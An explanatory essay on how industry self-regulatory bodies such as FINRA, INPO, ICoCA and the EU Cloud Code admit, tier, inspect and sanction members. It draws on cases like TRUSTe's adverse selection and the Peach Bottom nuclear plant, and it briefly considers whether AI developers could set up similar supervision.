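# How industry bodies supervise their members' safety, and whether AI developers could do the same

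## What does an industry body do when it supervises its members?

An industry body is an organisation whose members are firms in one industry. These bodies mostly lobby, advertise and share technical advice, but some also supervise their members. They decide which firms may join, set rules, check how well each member follows them, and act against members that do not. American nuclear operators, brokerage firms and chemical manufacturers all have some form of this supervision. The nuclear industry adopted it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, and the chemical industry after the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Some writers now propose this kind of supervision for the companies that train the most capable AI models.

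An industry body admits, grades, monitors and sanctions its members. A firm that wants to trade securities for the American public must apply for admission to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body that supervises brokers, and FINRA's *Guidance for New Member Applications (NMA)* explains the form that its membership staff review. An industry body can also grade members by scoring their safety performance. After BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, in *Deep Water* (2011), urged oil companies to set up a safety institute and to report their audit scores to their own boards and insurers. Members also need monitoring between scores, and FINRA's examiners do this by inspecting firms and investigating suspected violations. When a member fails, the body can sanction it.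 FINRA's sanctions range from a fine to a permanent bar, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

Which of these functions a body performs depends a good deal on what kind of body it is.

### Four kinds of body

People use "self-regulation" for organisations that have little in common. The table compares four of them by who writes the rules, who checks that members follow them, and who can punish members that don't.

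| Kind of body | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association (American Chemistry Council) | The members, through the association's board and committees | Often each member checks itself | The association, with expulsion as its last resort |
| Self-regulatory organisation, or SRO (FINRA) | The SRO, subject to a government agency's approval | The SRO's own examiners | The SRO, by fines, suspensions and bars; the agency can overrule it |
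| Standards body (International Organization for Standardization) | Technical committees, with many experts from industry | Outside auditors, if a firm hires them | Customers or regulators who insist on the standard |
| Independent certifier (the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals) | The certifier, or a standards body or government whose rules it applies | The certifier's surveyors | The certifier, by refusing or withdrawing its certificate |

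Unlike a trade association, an SRO has a supervising agency, and its rules have legal force. Funding does not distinguish the two, since FINRA, an SRO, also relies on fees from the industry.

An organisation can also fit more than one row of the table. The American Petroleum Institute (API) writes technical standards that drillers use around the world, runs certification programmes based on them, and is the oil industry's main lobbyist in the United States. In a chapter of its full report, *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission concluded that lobbying had compromised API as a source of drilling safety standards. An industry representative had told the commissioners that API's proposals increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already reach. The Commission therefore advised that the new safety institute stay separate from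 API and from any other trade association.

### How much the government hands over

In delegated supervision, government gives an industry body the work of checking firms, by law or by formal recognition. The degree of delegation varies, and at the lowest end government delegates nothing and the industry body runs only a private code. The standard example is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that every member of the association had to adopt the scheme, but firms set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had not yet expelled any firm from it. Part of the reason is that antitrust law restricts how far competitors may act together to penalise another firm, so an association may need a statute before it can enforce its code strictly.

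The state can take a larger role by recognising the industry's code. For years, the US Department of the Interior turned practices drafted by the American Petroleum Institute's technical experts into formal regulations. An agency that does this does not need to match the expertise of the industry's engineers, but any weakness in the industry's text becomes a weakness in the law. The National Commission found that at the time of the Macondo blowout, in which cementing was one of the things that went wrong, no meaningful federal rule governed how a company should cement a deepwater well or test the cement.

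At the third degree, the state accepts private accreditation as proof of compliance. Hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, must meet federal health and safety conditions. A hospital can have a state agency survey it, or it can get accreditation from a private body approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. CMS treats a hospital accredited this way as having met the conditions, an arrangement called deemed status. According to CMS's *Accrediting Organizations (AOs)*, an approved accreditor's standards must meet or exceed Medicare's, and its survey process must be comparable to that of the state agencies. The Joint Commission is one of nine bodies on the main list.

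Hospitals can choose between a state survey and private accreditation, and The Joint Commission's *Federal Deemed Status Fact Sheet* describes its accreditation as voluntary. Suppliers of MRI and CT scans outside hospitals have no such choice, because state agencies do not survey them and the law requires private accreditation before Medicare will pay. A statute once guaranteed the Joint Commission's standing as a hospital accreditor, but Congress revoked that guarantee in 2008. According to a CMS notice, the Joint Commission must now apply to the agency for recognition, on terms the agency sets.

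Delegation is fullest when an SRO has compulsory membership and legally binding rules. According to guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, most American brokers and dealers must register with the SEC and join an SRO. FINRA traces this duty to section 15(b)(8) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The section exempts firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to, and in 2023 the SEC sharply narrowed a further exemption. FINRA writes rules that bind every member once the SEC approves them. Because membership is compulsory, a broker that FINRA bars can no longer do business, while a chemical company that loses its place in the trade association can keep making chemicals.

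These degrees measure the authority a government has formally handed over, which can be quite different from a body's real power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American nuclear industry founded after Three Mile Island, has no supervising agency, so on paper it belongs near the bottom. Yet King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. INPO has this power because a nuclear operator relies absolutely on government permission to run its plant, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* points out. A backstop, meaning the government's power to step in when an industry body fails to act, can give the body much of the power that a formal grant of authority would.

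Proposals for AI differ over how much legal backing an industry body should have, and how soon. Thomas wants Congress to make membership compulsory in the Frontier Model Forum, an association of most of the leading developers, and to create a new supervising agency. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, predicts that governance will rely mainly on structured self-regulation in the near term, with federal purchasing rules to reinforce it and legislation only later.

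### Why rivals would police each other

Companies care whether their competitors are careful, even though a competitor's accident might bring them customers. The usual explanation is that outsiders judge the companies as a group.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees studied how the nuclear industry transformed its safety standards after Three Mile Island. The title echoes INPO's founding chairman, who said of the plants' owners, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." He had realised that an event at any American plant would affect all the others. Chemical executives talked the same way after Bhopal. A Dow Chemical vice president recalled realising that his company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from another company's accident.

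Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), call the reputation that such firms share an intangible commons. Any member can spoil it for the rest, much as any user can deplete a shared pasture or fishery. Outsiders cannot see how well a given plant prepares for accidents, so when one plant fails, they think less of every plant that resembles it. King and Lenox cite polls showing that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that only people living within a few miles of a plant told one company from another.

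The losses show up in share prices. Barnett and King cite earlier studies in which a drug company's recall reduced the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals by about 1%, and in which, when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. They also studied 735 firms with chemical operations from 1980 to 2000, and measured how the other firms' shares moved in the five days after each of 92 accidents. The harm to other firms grew after Bhopal. This supports the chairman's remark about hostages, though how much one firm's accident hurts the others varies, and can increase after a single notorious disaster.

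Governments, too, treat an industry as a single group. The United States could not work out which companies had filled its toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up. After the Macondo oil spill, it shut down every deepwater drilling rig, including those of companies with no connection to BP. A careful firm therefore has two reasons to want its careless rivals to improve: their failures damage its reputation, and it must follow any rules the government writes in response. The second reason seems to matter a great deal. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (King, Tuck School of Business) reports that effective programmes rely on the threat of government regulation or on outside pressure groups to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

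### What pulls the other way

Firms in an industry share a reputation, which gives them a common interest in safety. But each firm can also free ride, benefiting from the industry's better reputation while leaving the expense of safety to others.

Suppose that a company can spend $3 million on safety measures that raise the value of the whole industry by $10 million, and that firms share this gain in proportion to their size. The spending is worthwhile for the industry, but a firm with 5% of the business gets back only $0.5 million and does better by waiting for somebody else to act. A firm with 40% gets back $4 million and should go ahead even if nobody follows. King and Lenox make the same point, using DuPont as an example of a company so large that it gains from joining whatever the others do. They draw on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that large groups need sanctions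 to overcome free riding, while in smaller groups one or two members may care enough to carry the cost. So the biggest firms tend to have the strongest reason to set up a supervisor, and they will probably have the most say in how it works.

Olson's pessimism about large groups has its critics. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that had managed fisheries, forests and aquifers without a state forcing them to, where the users could negotiate rules, observe one another and enforce what they had agreed. Barnett and King add a commercial example, the hoteliers of Niagara Falls, who together limited development around the falls and so protected the view they all depended on. A chemical company cannot see the state of a rival's valves the way a hotelier can see a new building going up, so an industry body has to inspect them.

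Joining an industry body does not make a firm safer if the body is lax. King and Lenox distinguish two ways such a scheme can go wrong. The first is adverse selection, in which a weakly policed scheme tends to attract companies with poor records because they gain the most from its good name. The second is moral hazard, in which a member adopts the code on paper but skips the expensive parts. Both problems arise because membership makes firms look alike from outside. After an accident, a careless member can even point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Of the body's four functions, strict admission keeps out the worst firms, while grades, monitoring and sanctions keep members from neglecting the code after they join.

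None of this guarantees that the public benefits. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to other companies' share prices after the industry created Responsible Care. Safer plants could explain this, but so could better lobbying or the programme's thousands of plant tours and millions of dollars of advertising. Share prices reflect investors' losses from an accident, not the harm to people who live beside the plant. Judging whether an industry body's supervision makes its members safer therefore requires evidence from accidents, emissions and inspections rather than the industry's reputation.

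An industry body can also be captured, meaning that it serves the firms it supervises rather than the public. Thomas accepts this danger but replies that every form of regulation carries it, including the present one, in which technology companies lobby out of public view. That reply is fair up to a point, but an industry body has the firms inside it from the start. It could be lenient with all its members, or it could be strict in ways that suit its largest members and burden their smaller competitors. Outsiders might mistake the second kind of capture for rigour.

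## Who is admitted, and what do membership tiers decide?

An industry body that supervises its members has to decide how strict its entry requirements should be. Lax requirements let careless firms benefit from its reputation, while overly strict ones leave the firms that most need supervision outside its authority. Many bodies try to avoid this tradeoff by creating membership tiers, each with its own entry conditions, duties, fees or voting rights. A firm that can't yet meet the full standard joins the lowest tier and, in theory, moves up later.

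### What an applicant must prove

An applicant usually has to show that it meets the body's requirements and will probably keep meeting them. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) has published a lot about how it tests both. ICoCA oversees private security companies, which guard convoys, buildings and ships, often in countries where the rule of law has broken down. Governments and civil society organisations also belong to ICoCA and hold eight of the twelve seats on its Board, so it isn't strictly an industry body, but its tiers apply only to the companies and work much as they would in an ordinary industry body.

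To join ICoCA, a company submits an application and pays a joining fee. ICoCA's staff assess the application, and the Board approves or rejects it, according to minutes of a December 2023 Board meeting (ICoCA, 2024). The staff use a list of 550 indicators covering ICoCA's code of conduct and other human rights standards. They also check the company's legal status, owners and insurance, search for signs of crime or human rights abuse, look up its managers and owners in sanctions records, and, where relevant, ask civil society groups what they know. Every six months, the staff review what each membership tier requires.

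This method does not work for some applications. The Board discussed how to check a newly founded company that has no record to examine, and how to stay involved in dangerous places where security is a huge business but companies may fall short of the standard. Turning those companies away protects ICoCA's reputation but gives up any influence it might have had where guards are most likely to do harm.

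It matters who has the final vote, because industry directors may be judging a competitor. *The Articles of Association*, as ICoCA's founders first adopted them, require eight of the twelve directors to approve a Board decision, including at least two from each of the three groups. The security companies therefore cannot admit a firm by themselves, but three of their four directors could keep one out by withholding their votes.

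The more a rejection harms an applicant, the more the applicant needs a way to appeal. Most brokers that FINRA turns away cannot open for business, so FINRA's rules give an applicant 25 days to ask for a review by its National Adjudicatory Council, a committee that includes people from outside the industry. The applicant can then go to the SEC, and after that to a federal court. ICoCA's published admission steps end with the Board's decision. A security company can keep selling its services without ICoCA's approval, but according to ICoCA's *Private Security Companies*, governments require a connection with ICoCA when they invite bids for security contracts. A voluntary scheme can become close to compulsory once large customers insist on it, which strengthens the case for an independent appeal.

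### What a tier can measure

Some tiers sort members by size or type and determine what a firm pays and, in some bodies, how many votes it has. ICoCA, for instance, bases its annual dues on company revenue. The Frontier Model Forum admits only one type of firm, companies that develop frontier models. A customer can't tell from this kind of tier whether a member is careful.

Other tiers separate firms that have joined provisionally from full members, which have passed a set of checks. Tiers can also show how strong a firm's proof is or how well it performs, as INPO's grades for nuclear plants do.

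People easily confuse different kinds of membership tiers, because badges rarely come with an explanation of what their levels measure. A large company might pay the highest dues while holding only provisional status, and a "Level 3" firm might be safer than a "Level 1" firm or might only have better paperwork. The tiers in the table's three schemes look similar but measure quite different things.

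| Scheme | Tiers, lowest first | What a higher position means | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICoCA (private security) | Affiliate, Transitional Member, Certified Member | The company is closer to certification, or has it | An outside certification body, then ICoCA |
| EU Cloud Code of Conduct (cloud computing) | Level 1, Level 2, Level 3 | Outside audits support more of the company's claims | An accredited monitoring body |
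| Towards Sustainable Mining | C, B, A, AA, AAA | The mine manages a particular risk better | The mining company every year, an outside verifier every three years |

### Private security: stages and a moving deadline

ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021) defines the tiers for companies. An Affiliate must follow the code and accept reporting, monitoring and assessment, but it cannot vote and has no deadline for certification. A Transitional Member commits to getting certified within a set period and can vote in the meantime. A Certified Member has obtained certification.

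To qualify for certification, a company first needs a certificate from an outside body that ICoCA accepts. ICoCA's *Certification* lists the accepted standards as PSC.1 and ISO 18788 for security operations, and ISO 28007 for armed guards on ships. ICoCA then makes its own assessment, and the company's study of how its work affects human rights is central to it. ICoCA can therefore leave much of the technical auditing to specialists, but it depends on how well they do it.

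The certificate that ICoCA (2025) awarded to SGA Security lasts three years and covers the company's services in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. It attests that the company's systems and policies meet the code. It does not attest that guards follow those policies, which ICoCA checks separately through monitoring and complaints.

The deadline for reaching this standard has moved several times. ICoCA's founding rules let companies have membership rights without certification until a date that the members would set in 2016, and the date later became 30 September 2018. That deadline would have been hard to enforce. ICoCA's *Membership Update October 2017* (2017) counted 9 certified companies among 101 industry members, so expelling the rest would have left ICoCA with hardly any companies to supervise.

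The members instead amended the rules in 2017 and created the present Transitional tier. According to ICoCA's *Transitional Membership Process* (2020), each company had two years to obtain certification, starting in April 2018 or on the day it joined, whichever was later. Companies had to meet benchmarks along the way, and the Board could end the membership of any company that did not make an honest effort. A later factsheet from ICoCA (2020) gave members three years. ICoCA (2024) issued the Ugandan company NEC Security Services a 28-month Transitional certificate, valid to the end of 2026.

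A Transitional Member that misses its deadline loses its status until it obtains certification, but it may be able to stay on as an Affiliate. If it does, it loses its vote and no longer faces a deadline, but ICoCA continues to monitor it.

The certified share of ICoCA's membership has still risen a great deal. In its annual report, ICoCA (2025) counted 85 Certified Members, 22 Transitional Members and 70 Affiliates. Excluding Affiliates, who have no vote, 85 of 107 companies were certified, compared with 9 of 101 in 2017. It is less clear how many of the 85 moved up from a lower tier. Of the 34 companies that joined in the year to October 2025, 11 entered directly as Certified Members. No existing member or Affiliate gained certification between April and June 2024 (ICoCA, 2024) or between October and December (ICoCA, 2025), and three did between July and September 2025 (ICoCA, 2025). These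 are only three quarters, but they suggest that part of the improvement came from attracting companies that already met the standard.

### Cloud services: the same rules, with more or less proof

The EU Cloud Code of Conduct covers companies that store and process other organisations' data. It is based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Article 40 of the GDPR encourages industries to write codes that spell out what the law requires of them, and Article 41 lets a data protection authority accredit an independent body to monitor the firms that sign up. SCOPE Europe carries out this delegated supervision for the cloud code. Data protection authorities approved the code in May 2021, according to SCOPE Europe's *EU Cloud Code of Conduct*.

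A company signs up a particular cloud service rather than its whole business. EU Cloud CoC's *Levels of Compliance* explains that a service must meet all of the code's requirements at every level, and that the levels differ only in the evidence of compliance. At Level 1, the company reviews its own service, documents what it has done and confirms that the service complies, and SCOPE Europe verifies this using information from the company. At Level 2, independent certificates and audits support part of the claim, and SCOPE Europe checks the rest as it would at Level 1. At Level 3, independent certificates and audits support the whole claim.

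Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, is an example of Level 2. According to Microsoft's *EU Cloud Code of Conduct*, the company relied on outside audits against three international standards, which cover information security, the management of private data, and privacy in the cloud. It already had these certificates, so it did not have to prove the same facts twice.

The company chooses which level to apply for, and SCOPE Europe decides whether to grant it. SCOPE Europe can refuse Level 2 if the outside certificates cover too small a share of the code's requirements. The code lets SCOPE Europe decide what share is enough, so two Level 2 services may have quite different amounts of outside proof behind them. Approval is also temporary in practice. JD Supra's *What You Should Know about the EU Cloud* describes how SCOPE Europe repeats its assessment every year and can add others when it sees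 a need.

This arrangement may appeal to smaller companies because a firm that cannot afford repeated outside audits can still join, and it doesn't get easier rules. However, a Level 1 approval depends heavily on what the company chooses to show. SCOPE Europe must find the evidence convincing, but a reviewer can easily be convinced by an incomplete file.

### Mining: letters for performance

The Mining Association of Canada launched its Towards Sustainable Mining program in 2004 and requires its members to take part. Each mine gets a letter grade on each of several topics, such as how it manages tailings, the waste left after processing ore. Roughly, a C means the mine has no adequate system, a B means it has part of one, and an A means it follows good practice. Mines that go further get an AA or AAA.

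Companies score their own mines every year, and an outside verifier checks the scores every three years. The association publishes each mine's results. This is much stricter than the self-assessment in Responsible Care's early years. A mining company can still score its mines too generously between verifications, but it knows that someone will later check its evidence.

These letters are grades rather than membership tiers, since a C does not move a company into a lower class of membership. They also reflect how well a mine manages its risks, so a mine with AAA should be managing them better than a mine with A. A cloud service at Level 3 follows the same rules as one at Level 1 but has more outside evidence that it does. A mining company with many sites receives dozens of letters, which makes a bad result harder to hide behind a good average but also means that customers have to read the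 individual grades instead of relying on a logo.

### How tiers go wrong

Companies can become comfortable in the lowest tier and stay there. Affiliates, the lowest tier at ICoCA, make up 40% of its companies and have no deadline for moving up. Board minutes from 2023 describe the gap between Affiliates and Transitional Members as narrow, mainly because the two differ in that a Transitional Member must be working toward an outside certificate. At the same meeting, the staff and Board discussed changing the three-tier structure.

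There is a reasonable case for letting companies remain Affiliates. A small security firm in Somalia or Yemen may be unable to pay for certification, and ICoCA can monitor it and hear complaints about it as long as it stays a member. But if clients accept an Affiliate as readily as a Certified Member, a company has little reason to pay for an audit.

Clients could easily make that mistake. ICoCA's recruitment page lists certification, membership and affiliation together as government requirements for bidders, without specifying which contracts require which. The certificates also look alike. A Transitional Member's certificate names the same chair and executive director as a Certified Member's, and has a code that clients can scan to check it. The Transitional certificate states that the company has only passed an evaluation of its policies and promised to obtain certification, but a busy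 purchasing manager may miss this.

A body that depends on fees also has a financial reason to be generous with applicants, because every firm it admits adds to its income. ICoCA, for example, received about 680,000 Swiss francs from companies' dues and joining fees in 2024, or 39% of its revenue. It still spent 266,000 francs more than it earned that year, and its reserve fell by more than half.

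ICoCA seems to have resisted pressure to keep its entry standard low when it needed new members. Its staff told the Board in 2023 that they had added an extensive list of requirements for Affiliates and that each application now took longer to review. Government funding probably helps, since it made up more than half of ICoCA's revenue in 2024 and ICoCA therefore did not depend on the companies alone. A body without outside funding would find it harder to raise its standard in the same position.

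### What happened when a seal did little screening

TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal, which they could display as a sign that an independent organisation had looked at how they handled visitors' personal data. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman examined whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it.

Edelman measured trustworthiness independently of TRUSTe, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software downloaded programs from each site and checked them for spyware and similar unwanted code. It also signed up at each site with a new email address, so that any junk mail could be traced to the site that caused it. Edelman used these results to compare sites with and without a TRUSTe seal in a list of more than 500,000 popular websites.

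By SiteAdvisor's measure, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Most certified sites were fine, but a site with the seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it.

Edelman repeated the comparison using only complex commercial sites, in case the gap arose because the two groups were in different businesses. A site that sells things or collects personal details has more reason to want a privacy seal, and more opportunities to misbehave, than a site that only publishes text. The gap remained, and chance was an unlikely explanation for it.

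This is an example of adverse selection. Well-known shops already have their customers' trust, so the seal was worth most to dubious sites, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. Edelman found that sites with a competing seal, BBBOnLine, were slightly more trustworthy than average. The Better Business Bureau organisation ran that seal and examined applicants more closely than TRUSTe did. Two seals are too few to prove that screening made the difference, but the result is what one would expect if it did.

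TRUSTe certified how sites handled privacy, while SiteAdvisor tested for spyware and junk mail, so a site could have met TRUSTe's requirements and still failed SiteAdvisor's tests. This mismatch limits what the study shows, and it matters for other schemes too. It partly excuses TRUSTe, but it doesn't help visitors, who saw a seal with "trust" in its name and probably thought it covered more than it did.

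TRUSTe's checks after admission were also weaker than it claimed. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, alleged that in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, TRUSTe had not carried out the yearly recertification it advertised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle.

### Rules that keep tiers honest

A time limit on provisional membership is the most direct remedy for members that never move up, but ICoCA's experience shows that a deadline alone achieves little. If nine out of ten members are going to miss the deadline, the body will move it. Interim benchmarks help because the body finds out early which firms are falling behind and can deal with them a few at a time. Setting each firm's deadline from the day it joins, as ICoCA now does, also helps because the body never has to choose between enforcing a deadline and keeping most of its members.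 A firm that misses its deadline should lose something its customers will notice, and they probably won't notice the loss of a vote in the association's assembly.

Customers also need to tell the tiers apart at a glance. ICoCA's code forbids companies to claim certification before ICoCA has granted it. i-SIGMA, a trade association for firms that shred documents and store records, went further and withdrew two older member logos because people took them for proof of certification. i-SIGMA's chief executive explained in Recycling Today's *i-SIGMA updates language surrounding membership certification* that uncertified firms could from then on use only the general member logo, while certified firms could keep describing themselves by the name of their certificate. The EU Cloud Code dealt with a similar problem when privacy law changed. Services that had passed only a plausibility check under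 the old law received a mark labeled "Preliminary" so that nobody would confuse it with approval under the GDPR.

A public register lets customers check a firm's status without relying on the firm's own account. The United Nations Global Compact is a scheme in which companies pledge to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Its *Non-Communicating Participants* lists 4,786 participants that have not filed their required progress reports, with the deadline each one missed. The length of the list suggests that publicity alone does not make firms comply, but customers can still look up a supplier before signing a contract.

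A register is most useful when it gives the reason for a change in status. ICoCA's update for July to September 2025 lists two companies as terminated, but the monitoring and complaints table in its annual report shows no membership terminations for 2025. The two documents may be counting different things, such as terminations for unpaid dues in one and for misconduct in the other, but a client cannot tell what each one counts. The Evangelical Council for Financial Accountability (ECFA), which accredits American churches and charities, avoids this confusion with fixed wording. Its *Publication of Member Status Policy* sets separate public labels for an organisation that has closed, one that has merged with a non-member, one that has violated ECFA's standards and one that is still under review.

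## How does an industry body inspect and grade its members?

A member's tier or grade is only as reliable as the inspection behind it. INPO, the nuclear industry's institute, has inspected American plants since the early 1980s, and every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. The inspections are a form of peer review, with people from other members on the team, and they end with a grade from 1 to 5. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the nuclear industry as an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

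INPO keeps its inspection results private but has explained its method. Its fullest recent account, dated January 2025, is part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO's older *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) covers the grades in more detail. INPO wrote both accounts, so they describe how it intends the system to work.

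### One plant evaluation, in order

An evaluation starts from written standards, which INPO calls performance objectives and criteria. They describe how an excellent plant runs, so they are often stricter than federal law. They cover 15 areas, some specific to one department, such as maintenance or radiation protection, and others that apply to the whole plant, such as how well it learns from events elsewhere. The industry helps to write the standards, but INPO makes no exceptions for one company's circumstances. If a labour agreement conflicts with a standard, the company has to resolve the conflict itself.

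INPO adds to these standards when something goes wrong. Members send it reports of faults and near misses, more than 2,000 a year by 2007, and INPO turns the most serious lessons into recommendations that every plant must act on. The next team to evaluate each plant checks whether it has done so. According to INPO, one such team found a transformer problem that would probably have led to a catastrophic failure.

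The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant about every two years, alternating between large and small visits. The large visit is a peer review by about 18 to 25 people under the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators. The small visit, halfway between two large ones, has a core team of four, and INPO adds more people if it is concerned about the plant's recent performance. INPO adopted this arrangement in 2021 to spend less time at plants that run well.

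Many of the inspectors work for other members. INPO has about 375 staff, including employees on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and it expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. A large inspection team in 2007 included senior reactor operators, specialists from other companies, an employee of the host company and an executive as adviser. A maintenance supervisor who runs the same kind of pump at their own plant can spot a shortcut that a general auditor would miss, and can also take good ideas back. But borrowed inspectors know that their own plant will be inspected before long, which could make them too lenient.

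The team already knows a good deal about the plant when it arrives. Plants send INPO operating data every month, and an INPO employee who follows about six plants looks for early signs of decline. Inspectors may also visit beforehand, while the reactor is shut down for refuelling and the workload is heaviest. During the evaluation they watch people work and put the control room crew through simulated emergencies. A full evaluation covers far more than INPO's technical reviews (of a plant's steam generators, for example), which typically take a week of preparation and a week on site.

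The team then presents its findings at an exit meeting with the chief executive of the company that owns the plant. The chief executive's attendance matters because the plant manager may not control the budget or staffing that caused a problem. The written report lists strengths and areas for improvement. The team also passes on impressions that it can't fully document, so the company can look into possible problems before they affect the plant's results.

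At this meeting the chief executive also learns the plant's grade. The grade dates from 1983, when INPO prepared indicators for its annual workshop of chief executives. One was an overall assessment of each plant, based on the evaluations and the judgement of INPO's team managers and senior staff. INPO later turned this assessment into a number from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a plant whose margin of safety has shrunk substantially. Plants with a 1 or a 2 tend to be self-critical and keep their equipment in very good order, while at plants with a 3 or a 4 the leaders may set low standards and the staff may lack basic skills. In 2007 INPO said that no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

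The grade is a judgement rather than the output of a formula. Inspectors can consider things the operating data don't show, such as a defensive manager or a careless crew, but two teams might grade the same plant differently.

After the meeting, the company answers each finding in writing, and its promises go into the final report for the next team to check. Until then, INPO sorts plants into three levels of monitoring and gives weaker plants more attention. Plants at the most intensive level generally need a recovery plan with outside help. If a company won't cooperate, INPO can take the matter to its board of directors and eventually suspend its membership, though INPO had never suspended a member by 2007.

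### Who sees the grade

The public doesn't see the grade. INPO gives it to the chief executive in private, and members may not pass evaluation reports outside their own companies, with a few exceptions. Members that buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, have told INPO to let NEIL read the reports. INPO has also encouraged plants to let NRC staff read them on site, which gives the regulator access without putting a copy in its public files.

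Chief executives have also seen one another's grades. In his history of INPO, Rees described annual meetings at which INPO's president showed them each company's latest grades by name. But INPO lists the details behind a plant's grade among the things that members should not share, even with one another.

INPO defends confidentiality on the grounds that its inspectors depend on frank conversations. A technician is more likely to admit that his crew skips a test if the admission won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and INPO asks members to keep its documents out of litigation. Inspectors can also write more bluntly when their criticism won't affect a company's share price.

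### What gives the grade force

INPO cannot fine a plant or take away its licence, so the grade works only if the chief executive has a reason to care about it. In a slide presentation, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed tough language, numerical grades, pressure from the industry and insurance rates among the sources of accountability.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attributes the effect of INPO's grades mainly to peer pressure. The executives who compare grades at INPO's meetings are hostages of one another, as its founding chairman put it, so an executive with a 4 faces a room of people who think he is endangering their business. He probably also knows many of them personally, because there are few nuclear companies.

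NEIL, a mutual insurer owned by its members, gives plants a financial reason to earn good grades from INPO. Members share the cost of one another's claims, and NEIL uses INPO's inspections to decide whom to insure and what to charge, so a plant with a poor grade can expect to pay more. INPO also warned that suspension would limit a company's ability to get insurance, which makes suspension a serious threat even though INPO cannot close a plant.

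The NRC backs this system with its power to close a plant. If INPO's inspectors find a breach of federal rules, they tell the company to report it, and INPO makes sure the NRC finds out if the company doesn't. Under a written agreement, NRC employees can watch some evaluations, with the member's consent, and use operating data that INPO collects. The NRC comes close to delegating its supervision of training, because it accepts accreditation by the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which INPO convenes and supports, as a way for plants to meet federal training rules. The board makes its own decisions, and in 2007 no more than two of its five sitting members could come from utilities. In 2006 it renewed accreditation for 148 of 160 training programmes and put the other 12, at two plants, on probation.

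The regulator's own inspections may become lighter. In a 2026 paper, NRC staff proposed changes to the agency's oversight of reactors, partly in response to an executive order to "reduce unnecessary burdens". The staff want to concentrate on what is most important to safety, which may well be sensible. But the changes would leave more of the routine checking to INPO, whose authority depends partly on the NRC's.

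### Peach Bottom: a grade that the company ignored

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of all these pressures in the 1980s. Its grades are public only because INPO's president, Zack Pate, included them in a January 1988 letter to the company's board, and the company's president, Austin (1988), then sent the letter to the NRC.

INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low", and sent another letter because the company's managers had been so defensive at the exit meeting. In April 1986 a small INPO team checked on progress, and Pate met the two top executives privately after operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. INPO found some improvement at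 its next evaluation, in October 1986, and raised the grade to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. That month it had received information that control room operators were sleeping on duty or leaving their posts, and had confirmed it (Victor Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that the sleeping had gone on for at least five months, so it had begun by about the end of October 1986, close to the time when INPO's inspectors decided that the plant was improving.

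Six General Electric engineers exposed it. Philadelphia Electric had hired them to make the shifts more professional, and they went to the NRC after complaining to the company without result. Witnesses in the company's internal investigation also described video games, rubber band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Inspectors on a scheduled visit would have had trouble discovering this, because even a careless crew can stay awake while being watched.

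The NRC hadn't discovered it either, although it knew the plant had problems. In June 1986 it had proposed a $200,000 penalty for repeated operator errors, which it blamed partly on complacency, and that November its chairman had spoken privately to the chief executive about the plant's performance. The insurer, NEIL, also had a source of warning, because it required access to INPO's reports as a condition of insurance and Philadelphia Electric had agreed to this in 1984. The plant still ran for more than a year after it first received a 5.

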